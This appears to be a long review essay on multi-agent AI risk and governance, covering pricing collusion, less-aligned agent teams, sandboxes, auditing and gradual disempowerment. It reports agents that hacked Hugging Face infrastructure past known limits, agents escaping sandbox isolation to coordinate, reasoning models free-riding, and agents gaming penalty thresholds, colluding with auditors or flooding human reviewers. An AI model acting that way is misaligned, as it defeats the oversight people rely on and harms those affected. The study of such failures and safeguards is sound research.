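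This is the best evidence that ordinary software can harm many people through interaction alone, but it doesn't prove collusion. The researchers inferred who had adopted the software and don't know whether rivals were using the same program, and Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company. Even if the programs did collude, a company that adopted one on its own initiative would not break competition law in most countries, because a violation generally requires communication between competitors.

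Companies have since begun to use language models for pricing. Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues claim to have run the first experiments on whether such models keep prices high without being told to. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested such models in a harsher market, where every buyer goes to the cheapest seller. Standard learning algorithms mostly compete in that market, with 25 of 28 pairings near the competitive price after ten million rounds.

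With language models, the result depended on how the researchers set them up. Agents that saw all past prices, including their rival's, and set a new price every round could keep prices high against agents of the same kind. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits and revised their pricing plan periodically moved towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its prompt will miss part of what determines the price. That supports the complaint that rules for models may target the wrong thing, although in this case an inspector could test the whole setup in a simulated market.

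### Learning from machines that learned from people

A machine can also cause harm by changing the data it learns from. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the example of predictive policing, which Ensign and colleagues studied in 2018. Police observe more crime in areas they patrol more heavily, and the software uses these observations to send still more police there. This feedback loop can keep escalating even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go, because they record little in the places they have stopped visiting.

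People's judgement can also be part of such a loop. The psychologists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In one task, people briefly saw a group of faces and judged whether the faces were more happy or more sad overall. They chose "sad" about 53% of the time, and an algorithm trained on their answers chose it about 65% of the time. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers became more inclined to say "sad" themselves, and this effect was stronger than when people saw other people's answers. Participants often didn't realise how much the AI had influenced them.

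Judging faces in a laboratory has low stakes, and it's unclear how well the result carries over to doctors or loan officers, who get some feedback on their mistakes. But an unintended bias of only three percentage points was enough to start the loop.

Tsvetkova and colleagues describe a related pattern on Twitter (now X), where bots make up an estimated 9% to 15% of users. The bots link to true and false stories from unreliable sites equally often, but people prefer the false ones and pass them on.

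### Teams of agents that behave well alone

Rival sellers and strangers on social media don't share a goal, so unsurprisingly they sometimes produce bad results. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that a team of AI agents can be less aligned than a single agent even when its members all have the same task and the same ethical training.

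Most of the team works at Anthropic, and the main experiments used the company's Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers gave 12 tasks both to a single agent and to an "AI organization" of several agents with different roles. In ten tasks, the agents acted as consultants to a business. These tasks were based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, such as a bank that increased its profits through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote a program to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In every task, a less ethical solution could serve the business goal better.

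On average, the organizations scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics, measured as adherence to the principles Anthropic had published for Claude. In the consulting tasks, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because single agents refused more often, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed all refusals. Because a language model had done the grading, the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which came from organizations and which from single agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the organizations 0.38 and the single agents 0.72.

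The transcripts suggest two reasons. The first is that dividing the work narrowed what each agent thought about. An agent that only had to produce financial projections didn't ask whether the plan was fair, whereas a single agent considered the whole problem. The second is that agents that objected had little effect. In the consulting tasks, colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had designed a more balanced algorithm itself, but approved the plan without comment.

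Later results narrow the finding. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics penalty for working as an organization fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the news task, the newer model was more ethical overall, but the gap stayed at 0.14. OpenAI's GPT models had no consistent gap. The tasks were designed to set profit against ethics, so they don't measure how often the problem arises in ordinary work.

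Großmann uses this study and several others to argue that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be aligned as a group. In one of the others, agents tended to conform, and the group ended up with the opposite of the opinion each agent held by default when alone. In another, changing the order in which agents spoke changed the group's decision, even though the models and prompts were identical. Großmann concedes that none of these studies showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

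His claim is clearly right if alignment means doing what the owner wants. A pricing program that maximises its owner's profit is aligned in that sense, and two such programs can still overcharge everybody in town. A defender of alignment could reply that a program aligned with society would not take part. Großmann answers that such a program would have to foresee the consequences of its actions in a complicated world, and that many harmful steps look innocent on their own. An AI might explain an unfamiliar software system, interpret some logs and adapt some code, all of which are permissible, and thereby enable a small hacking group to break into a target the group would otherwise have given up on.

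Aligning individual agents can help the group substantially. The upgrade to Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. Großmann regards alignment as an important form of risk control and objects only to treating it as a complete solution.

A 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how hard it can be to separate the two pictures of AI danger. According to Großmann, METR called it a misalignment incident. AI agents recognised that people had not intended an attack on outside infrastructure, but carried on anyway. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it".

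The first half of that reason fits the single-agent picture. The agent had a goal, could not reach it by permitted means, and overrode a limit that it understood, much as Bostrom's argument about intermediate goals would lead us to expect. The second half fits the worry about human-machine social systems, since the agent treated other agents' behaviour as permission. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving the same impossible task to one agent working alone. If it attacked just as readily, the group made no difference. If it stopped, then training each agent separately would not solve the whole problem.

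### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the most thorough catalogue of such failures. It sorts them by the agents' goals and by how people want the agents to behave. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. Conflict occurs when agents have different goals and reach a result that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as in the petrol market.

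To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained one language model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. Each followed a sound rule for letting an ambulance through, but one pulled to the right and the other to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

Their examples of conflict include a test by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of agents shared a lake full of fish, a pasture, or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 language models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In a war game by Rivera and colleagues, AI agents ran eight countries, and all five models tested showed some form of escalation, although peaceful options were available. In a more trivial example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in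 town so that its user can choose later, but this would stop working if everyone had such an assistant.

The models in these tests are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion. These problems come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents may pursue more effectively. Even an agent that serves its user faithfully will compete with agents that serve other users.

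Collusion would also undermine one of the main ideas for keeping AI safe, which is to have AI systems check one another. Evans and colleagues want governments to rely on such checks, and many technical proposals also depend on them. The checks work only if the checker doesn't collude with the system it is checking.

### Groups that machines improve

Tsvetkova and colleagues also found many cases in which adding machines made a group work better. In one set of experiments, people in a network had to coordinate their choices and often got stuck on a poor arrangement. Adding slightly random bots in central positions helped the group find a solution sooner, even when people knew they were dealing with bots. Combining the judgement of clinicians and algorithms improved cancer diagnosis, and an analysis of 71 years of professional Go games suggests that human players became more inventive after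 the program AlphaGo appeared in 2016.

Wikipedia is probably the most useful example for policy. Its bots fix errors, sort articles and catch vandals, and they make a disproportionate share of the edits for their number. When one of the main anti-vandalism bots went down, the site cleaned up vandalism more slowly but eventually caught up, because other bots and human editors with different methods were doing the same job. The trading programs of 2010 were much less varied.

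These benefits depend a good deal on how the bots are designed and whether people can identify them. Bots that always cooperate can encourage people to cooperate, but in some experiments the effect disappeared when people could tell which players were bots. Bots trained to imitate human players adapted more slowly than people and made mixed groups perform worse. Many of these results come from small laboratory games or simulations. Still, they show that adding machines does not always cause more trouble.

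### Losing influence gradually

None of the failures described so far would threaten humanity as a whole. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the same kind of process could threaten humanity on a larger scale, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by AI systems to seize power.

They begin by arguing that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because these institutions need people. We hardly notice this dependence because it has always been there. Companies need workers, and workers have wages to spend, so companies make what workers want. Consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy, and labour's share of national income stayed near 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reason to keep them reasonably content.

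If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, the dependence fades. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. People stop training for jobs they expect machines to take over soon, which makes the switch to machines more necessary. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to listen to its citizens. In the milder outcome, people remain well off but have little say in what the economy produces. In the harsher one, they can no longer afford land, energy or even food, because AI-run businesses can pay more for the same resources.

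Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed this happening, their tools for stopping it would weaken at the same time. People might use the state to protect their economic power, but companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and they don't think aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would be enough.

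This argument is much more speculative than the studies of prices or teams. Each step is plausible, but the conclusion holds only if every step does and the trend continues for a long time without a serious reversal. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the feedback that would slow the trend. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back.

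Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He sees early signs of resistance to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which writers demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions and will adopt AI at different speeds.

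He makes a good case that the change would not be smooth, but a weaker one that resistance would succeed. By his own account, the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. They add that a state with AI-run security forces might have little to fear from a revolution. Differences between countries help only if those that adopt AI slowly can compete with those that adopt it fast.

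Which side is right may therefore depend on when people resist. As long as companies and governments still depend on human work, organised resistance can change how they use AI, and Jedlička is right that forecasts should allow for it. He doesn't rule out an AI takeover or gradual disempowerment. He even thinks gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, but by then a strike might do employers little harm.

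## What would safety policy for human-machine systems consist of?

Evans and colleagues want as much effort to go into building institutions for AI agents as into building the agents. They say little in their essay about what these institutions would do day to day. Other researchers have proposed specific instruments and tested a few, mostly in simulations.

An invented case makes the instruments easier to compare. A hospital has an AI agent that buys its supplies from other companies' agents. One afternoon, the price of a bag of saline rises from $2 to $5. There are at least four possible explanations:

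- A factory has closed and saline really is scarce.
- The sellers' agents have learned to keep prices high without any agreement.
- Agents buying for many hospitals have read one another's orders as a sign of shortage, and all of them are stocking up.
- Someone has hijacked the hospital's agent by hiding instructions on a supplier's web page.

If saline is scarce, the high price is useful because it gives factories a reason to make more, and a policy that held it down could do harm. If sellers are keeping prices high or buyers are rushing to buy, each agent may be doing exactly what its owner wants, so testing the agents one at a time would find no fault. The hospital's purchasing manager sees only the invoices and can't tell which explanation is right.

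### Penalties instead of promises

Developers usually align a language model by training it on people's judgements of its answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose institutional alignment, which governs agents through roles, rules and mutual checks as well as training. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles regardless of who fills them. A hospital's purchasing agent could likewise have duties and limits that stay the same when the hospital switches to a different model.

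Rules don't help if agents ignore them. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in a simulated market where a language model ran each of two firms and decided how much of two products to make. The firms could collude by dividing the market so that each had one product nearly to itself. Using six combinations of models, the researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, each model's instructions included a written ban. In the third, software watched the public market data and applied a published ladder of penalties that began with a warning, rose to fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and ended in suspension. Firms that stopped colluding could return to good standing.

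Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written ban and 5.6% with penalties. The ban did not reliably reduce collusion, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more under it.

The penalties make collusion unprofitable. If p is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty, S is the expected cost of that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, a purely selfish firm has no reason to collude when pS ≥ Δπ. For example, if collusion earns an extra $1,000 and leads to a penalty a quarter of the time, the penalty has to cost at least $4,000. A regulator can raise either the penalty or the chance of detection.

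The result is encouraging, but 81 of the 90 runs with penalties included at least one warning, fine or suspension, so the threat alone seldom deterred the firms. The software also checked for two of the signs that the researchers used to score collusion, how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated a product. A firm that learned to stay just under the limits would therefore have appeared to stop colluding even if it hadn't. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed limits encourage this kind of gaming. The researchers could also calculate what competition would look like because they had set the firms' costs. Nobody has that information about saline, so a regulator would find it much harder to tell collusion from scarcity.

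Agents can also cheat one another, which calls for a different remedy. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a barter market of 18 agents, each of which made one good and needed two others. An agent could accept a delivery and send nothing back. They compared eight arrangements, including reputation scores, contracts and fines, while adding more cheats. The arrangement that held up best was mediation, in which agents could hand a trade to a neutral party that carried it out for both sides. They then rewrote the cheats' instructions several times to make the cheats more effective. The strongest version reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but the market didn't collapse.

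This mediator was part of the simulation software, so the cheats could not bribe or hack it. A real mediator would need protection from both.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

Punishing violations requires detecting them first, and Evans and colleagues want governments to have their own AI systems for this, built around values such as transparency, equity and due process. Without such tools, they expect the US securities regulator to rely on business graduates with Excel spreadsheets to oversee AI-assisted trading platforms. In their examples, a labour department's AI would check hiring for disparate impact, where an apparently neutral procedure disadvantages one group, and a court's AI could check whether a government agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Private systems would in turn check the government's.

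*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) also borrows from constitutional design. It treats some AI systems as a fourth power in society, next to people, the state and enterprises, and proposes that each of the four check the others. "Power" here describes influence, and the paper doesn't propose legal personhood for AI.

An auditor that runs on the same model as the system it audits will probably share its mistakes, and using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers had since become known. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some answers had probably leaked into the training data, which may have distorted these figures.

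Suppose two auditing systems each miss 10% of violations. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a given violation 1% of the time. If their misses correlate at 0.78, the middle of that range, both miss it about 8% of the time, and the second auditor adds little. Forecasting errors may not predict auditing errors well, but other studies also suggest that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes also become more similar as models become more capable, and that language models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. A public auditor might therefore be lenient towards the private systems whose faults it shares.

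Shared faults are especially harmful in hiring. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in language models to unequal rates of systemic exclusion, in which the same applicants are rejected everywhere they apply.

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, suggests choosing evaluators from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Each evaluator would record its judgement before seeing the others', and everyone would know which model it ran on. This should help somewhat, but the correlations across companies limit how much.

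A better reply is to give the auditor an easier job. Hiring software has to guess who would be a good employee, whereas a test for disparate impact can begin by counting how many applicants from each group get an interview. An ordinary program can do that without a language model's biases. The software that detected collusion in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment used fixed statistical rules and no language model. So the labour-department example is more practical than it first appears, if the department can get the data. Deciding whether an unusual contract or a sudden price rise has an innocent explanation takes more judgement, and the shared errors matter there.

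In the saline case, a competition authority's AI could compare prices and orders across the whole market. If orders had surged before prices rose, buyers rushing in together would be a more likely explanation than collusion. But if the sellers' agents had learned to keep prices high without communicating, the authority would have no violation to pursue under most countries' competition law, so better detection would help little unless the law changed.

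### Whose agent is it?

An authority that finds a problem also needs to know whom to contact. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the necessary systems to roads. Training improves individual drivers, but traffic also needs lights, speed cameras and licence plates. They propose three counterparts to the licence plate:

- *Identity binding* links an agent, or what it does, to a person or company. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it until a court asks.
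- *Certification* lets an outsider vouch for facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use and how much it may do without approval.
- An *agent ID* identifies one running copy of an agent, carries its certificates, and can connect it to any further agents it creates.

Courts need this information quickly. For each act by an agent, they may have to establish whom it acted for, whether it had the authority, and who must pay for any damage. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that no legal process or technical protocol can answer such questions as fast as agents act, and calls this the "legal attribution gap". *How to Count AIs* (2026) illustrates how hard it could be to trace responsibility with the example of an agent that starts 17 copies of itself, consults a rival company's model and delegates work to others. It compares the remedy to the "know your customer" rules that require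 banks to check who their clients are.

Törnberg accepts the objection that rules for agents make sense only if someone can hold agents to them, and concludes that accountability has to rest on the people or organisations that operate the agents. An agent can't go to prison, and an operator who deletes a badly behaved one can start an identical copy a second later. Reputation also means little for something so easy to replace. Company law already works in much the same way, since a firm often has to pay for what its staff do.

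This answer covers only agents with an honest operator and a traceable ID. A criminal could still run an agent anonymously on a private computer, although other agents could refuse to deal with unidentified ones. Certificates can also mislead. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal to websites but often didn't check their privacy policies, and one study found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Tying every agent to a person would also make life harder for whistleblowers and others with good reasons to stay anonymous.

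IDs would help the hospital most against hijacking and disguise. Its agent could refuse an offer from a supplier with no verified owner, and an investigator might discover that three apparent competitors belonged to one company. But if four unrelated sellers with valid IDs all charged $5, the IDs would not show whether they had done anything wrong.

Some of the basic standards already exist. In late 2024, Anthropic released its Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data. In 2025, Google released Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate with each other, and signed up large companies to use it. But these protocols mainly make it easier for agents to work together, which could cause a network of agents to grow faster than the means to control it.

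Early choices about standards may also be hard to undo. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet. It doesn't verify the routes that networks announce, and in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide. A safer version has been slow to spread because whoever switches first gains little until others switch too.

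### Markets built for agents

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance how the agents' market works. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind present the most detailed plan for this in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They suspect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a patchwork of agents with complementary skills. Tests of individual models could miss it because no single agent would be generally intelligent.

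One proposal would have agents trade inside a sandbox, an enclosed market whose manager controls what goes in and out. To enter, an agent would need an ID tied to its legal owner and would have to meet basic safety standards. Before taking on a risky task, it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The deposit would help hold the agent's operator accountable, because the money would be lost even if the operator deleted the agent.

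The operator would also charge agents for the trouble they cause others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with entries that were 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because the clutter makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. A tiny tax on each interaction would discourage agents from bombarding one another with offers. Insurers could add pressure by charging more for riskier agents or refusing to cover them.

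How sealed the market should be may depend on the industry. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that agents for higher-risk sectors may first need testing in a sandbox with no connection to the outside. The hospital's agent could spend a month making simulated purchases of saline from copies of its suppliers' agents. If other buyers rushed to buy whenever one of them placed a large order, the hospital would find out without losing any money. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source environment for such experiments, in which agents for customers order food from agents for restaurants. Its experiments test whether fake credentials or hidden instructions can distort a market. The results of a sandbox test are a less reliable guide to the next month if the suppliers have updated their agents by then.

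A market that does real business can't be completely sealed. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that every useful connection to the outside is also a way for problems to spread. They propose that people approve important actions but admit that agents could produce more approval requests than people can check.

A sandbox can fail to isolate the agents inside it. OpenAI intended about 1,200 agents to work in isolation during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. As Törnberg recounts, the agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. One of the best-resourced AI companies failed to contain agents that it was testing for hacking ability, which suggests that a market operator shouldn't rely on a sandbox alone.

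The designers disagree about how much the agents should know. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the exact conditions that trigger an intervention, because a clever agent would otherwise stop just short of meeting them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues publish everything. *Institutional AI* (2026), a companion paper on their general framework, points out that regulators can then inspect the rules without seeing any company's private code. A market could combine the two approaches, as tax offices do when they publish the tax rules and penalties but not how they choose whom to audit.

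Whoever runs the market would have a lot of power over it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful company, or a group of agents, could take over the controls and use them against everyone else. They call for safeguards but don't have a worked-out solution.

### Stopping the market

Tomašev and colleagues also want circuit breakers, automatic rules that slow or stop trading when something looks wrong. Stock exchanges have used them for decades, so there is experience to judge them by. During the 2010 flash crash, a five-second pause in trading ended the fall in futures prices.

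Badly designed halts can backfire. In January 2016 China began pausing share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, and the authorities then suspended it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. Hospitals' agents might similarly rush to buy saline if they expected trading to stop.

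The proposal for agents is more gradual. The operator could start by slowing down one unusually fast agent or raising its fees, and would pause all non-essential activity only as a last resort. Possible triggers include a sudden increase in transactions and one group of agents buying up a resource. Full trading would resume after people had worked out what happened.

No central exchange can halt agents on the open internet, but Chan and colleagues propose a partial substitute called agent channels. Online services would give agents a separate entrance, perhaps with a simpler interface and higher limits to attract them. In an emergency, a service could close that entrance and leave the human one open. This would work only if most agents used the channels, and Chan and colleagues warn that it may be too late to establish the habit once agents can easily use ordinary websites.

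A halt would help the hospital most during panic buying, because the buyers' agents would have no new orders to react to. It might also limit the damage from a hijacked agent. It would not stop prices from creeping up over six months, because such a gradual rise would not trigger it. An investor can usually wait 15 minutes, or a day, but a hospital running out of saline may not be able to. Its staff would need a way to order by phone while the agents were offline, and practice in using it.

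### Reporting what went wrong

Investigators could learn little from one hospital's strange invoice, but they could see a pattern if 40 hospitals reported the same jump in their invoices on the same afternoon. Chan and colleagues propose that both people and agents file incident reports, because a developer often can't see what its agent did to someone else's agent. Reports from the other side of a transaction may also be the only information available about agents that people run on their own computers.

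In January 2025, some AI companies paid outsiders to find flaws, and several civil society groups collected incident reports, but governments and companies did not have to respond to those reports. Several legislatures have since required some developers to report serious incidents. These duties fall on developers, but in this case a hospital would probably be the first to notice a problem.

Agents could also send thousands of plausible false reports, perhaps to distract a regulator from a real incident. Requiring a verified identity for each report would reduce that risk. Companies may keep quiet about incidents that embarrass them, which is why aviation lets people report some incidents confidentially. But confidentiality makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, so a regulator may need one reporting system for learning from incidents and another for enforcement.

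### Adapting society instead of the AI

All the instruments so far act on agents or on the places where they meet. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ask what else could change if the AI stayed the same. They think such changes will matter more as powerful AI gets cheaper. By one estimate, the computing power to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Governments can't supervise everyone who will eventually be able to afford such a model.

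Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI in three stages: someone uses AI in a risky way, this causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Society can intervene before each stage.

| Type of measure | What it prevents or limits | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | The risky use | A regulator lets agents buy essential supplies alone only after successful trials |
| Defence | The initial harm | A manager has to approve any price far above last month's |
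| Remedy | The damage that follows | The hospital keeps a week's stock and can reverse a bad purchase |

Unlike the other instruments here, the stock of saline protects patients for a week whatever caused the price to jump, so nobody has to distinguish collusion from scarcity first. But it costs money, and it can't protect the hospital's budget from prices that stay high for a year. It could even worsen a rush to buy if every hospital's agent restocked by the same rule on the same day.

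Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, which would let people reverse agents' transactions much as they can reverse credit card purchases. If buyers could undo any mistake for free, they might stop supervising their agents, so rollbacks could carry a fee, like the excess on an insurance policy. Some consequences can't be undone, such as the hospital cancelling an operation for lack of saline.

Societies often adapt too slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking took decades after its dangers were widely understood, and AI changes much faster than cigarettes did. They recommend that companies release new models in stages so that others have time to prepare. The order in which a government introduces these measures also matters. Chan and colleagues point out that IDs and shared protocols are of little use until many others adopt them, but a single hospital can start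 requiring approval for unusual purchases immediately. Törnberg hopes to learn faster which rules work by giving identical groups of agents different rules and comparing the results. As an illustration, he presents MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI research agents that applies five of his seven design principles.

Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks before AI tools that find software flaws had become widespread. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. The measures it lists include screening orders for synthetic DNA and planning responses to AI-assisted cyberattacks.

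It is also unclear what would count as success. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which builds partly on Bernardi and colleagues' work, proposes a way to measure a society's resilience to advanced AI, and notes a tension between preserving how things work and changing them. After the saline crisis, one hospital might go back to human buyers while another helped to redesign the market, and both could say they had recovered.

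### Agents that outsmart the rules

A sufficiently capable AI might defeat all of these safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues themselves acknowledge that it could flood human reviewers with requests, persuade them to let it through, keep its behaviour just under every threshold, or take over the market's own controls.

Their reply is to use many layers of defence, so that one layer catches what another misses. They acknowledge that this works only if the layers fail for largely unrelated reasons. But several of the layers depend on AI overseers and AI judges, which may share blind spots with one another and with the agents they monitor. This makes the cheaper, more mundane layers, such as spending limits, deposits and a reserve stock of saline, look more valuable.

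Tomašev and colleagues also argue that many agents may be easier to govern than one superintelligence, because an operator can more easily record exchanges between agents than interpret what happens inside a single mind. That seems right as long as the agents communicate openly, but the agents in OpenAI's evaluation didn't.

More capable agents may also be less cooperative. Ng and Shen cite experiments by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in which language models could contribute to a common fund and pay to punish those that didn't. Ordinary models contributed 69% to 94% of the time, but reasoning models contributed 27% to 63% of the time. The reasoning models generated explicit arguments that they would gain by letting others contribute.

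Better rules can't fully solve this problem. Ng and Shen also describe a proof by Huang and colleagues that when contracts can't cover every situation, no mechanism can completely close the gap between what self-interested agents do and what is best for the group. Agents that give some weight to the group's welfare can close it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore require every agent in their market to be individually aligned as well. Even under the best market rules, the hospital would be safer if its suppliers had trained their agents not to exploit a shortage.

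## Can policy address both risks at once?

Tomašev and colleagues want both good market rules and well-trained agents, because either could fail. Many researchers similarly think that governments should prepare both for a single very powerful AI and for networks of people and machines. This is the most common reply to the misdirection argument, but its supporters give quite different reasons, some better than others.

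### A poor way to sort problems

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) describes two communities of researchers, one working on immediate problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, and the other on less certain ones such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. It argues that seeing the two as disconnected is a mistake, because policies and collaborations set up now could affect how things go later, and because people working on present problems could use the other community's forecasts and contingency plans. An earlier paper, *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2018), suggests that both sides could promote better norms among AI researchers, safer designs, and policies that cover both the near and long term.

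Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and argued that the labels themselves cause confusion, because they combine four separate choices:

- *capabilities*: whether to study today's AI or much more advanced AI;
- *impacts*: whether to study immediate effects or effects far in the future;
- *certainty*: whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones;
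- *extremity*: whether to study effects of every size or mainly the largest.

Each is a matter of degree, and someone can be at one end of one scale and the opposite end of another. Today's AI could have very long-lasting effects, for example if biased software makes inequality hard to reverse. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such questions because the questions fit neither label.

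Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how the labels mislead people in debate. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about whether work on the danger was important and feasible now, which the survey couldn't settle.

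This is a good answer to people who divide the field into present harms and science fiction. It is a much weaker answer to Evans and colleagues, because none of the four scales measures whether the danger comes from one system or from many.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) set the disagreement aside. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people settle on a practical rule without having to agree on the reasons for it. Countries with incompatible philosophies endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. Stix and Maas think the method suits cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent.

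They give four examples for AI: norms about publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, measures against disinformation, and protection from opaque surveillance and manipulation. A privacy law, for instance, could win support both from people who worry about companies that profit from watching their customers and from people who worry that a future government could use the same tools to make its values permanent.

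Stix and Maas expect a united community to have more influence, and they cite historical cases in support. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who agreed on a concrete goal, opposing defences against ballistic missiles, helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence over policy as a result. These cases are suggestive, but three or four chosen examples can't show that unity made the difference.

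They acknowledge that such an agreement may break down suddenly when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome, in their view, is agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which hides the dispute without producing a rule.

### Present harms that accumulate

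A more ambitious version of the reply is that the two concerns may be one. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive route to existential catastrophe, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt disaster, from an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's institutions over time until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the accumulative route to climate change, where each emission is minor. This route ends in a sudden collapse, unlike the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

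Her scenario is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Household devices have become entry points for hackers. An AI-driven cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People who no longer trust any source of information can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Any one of these problems might be manageable on its own.

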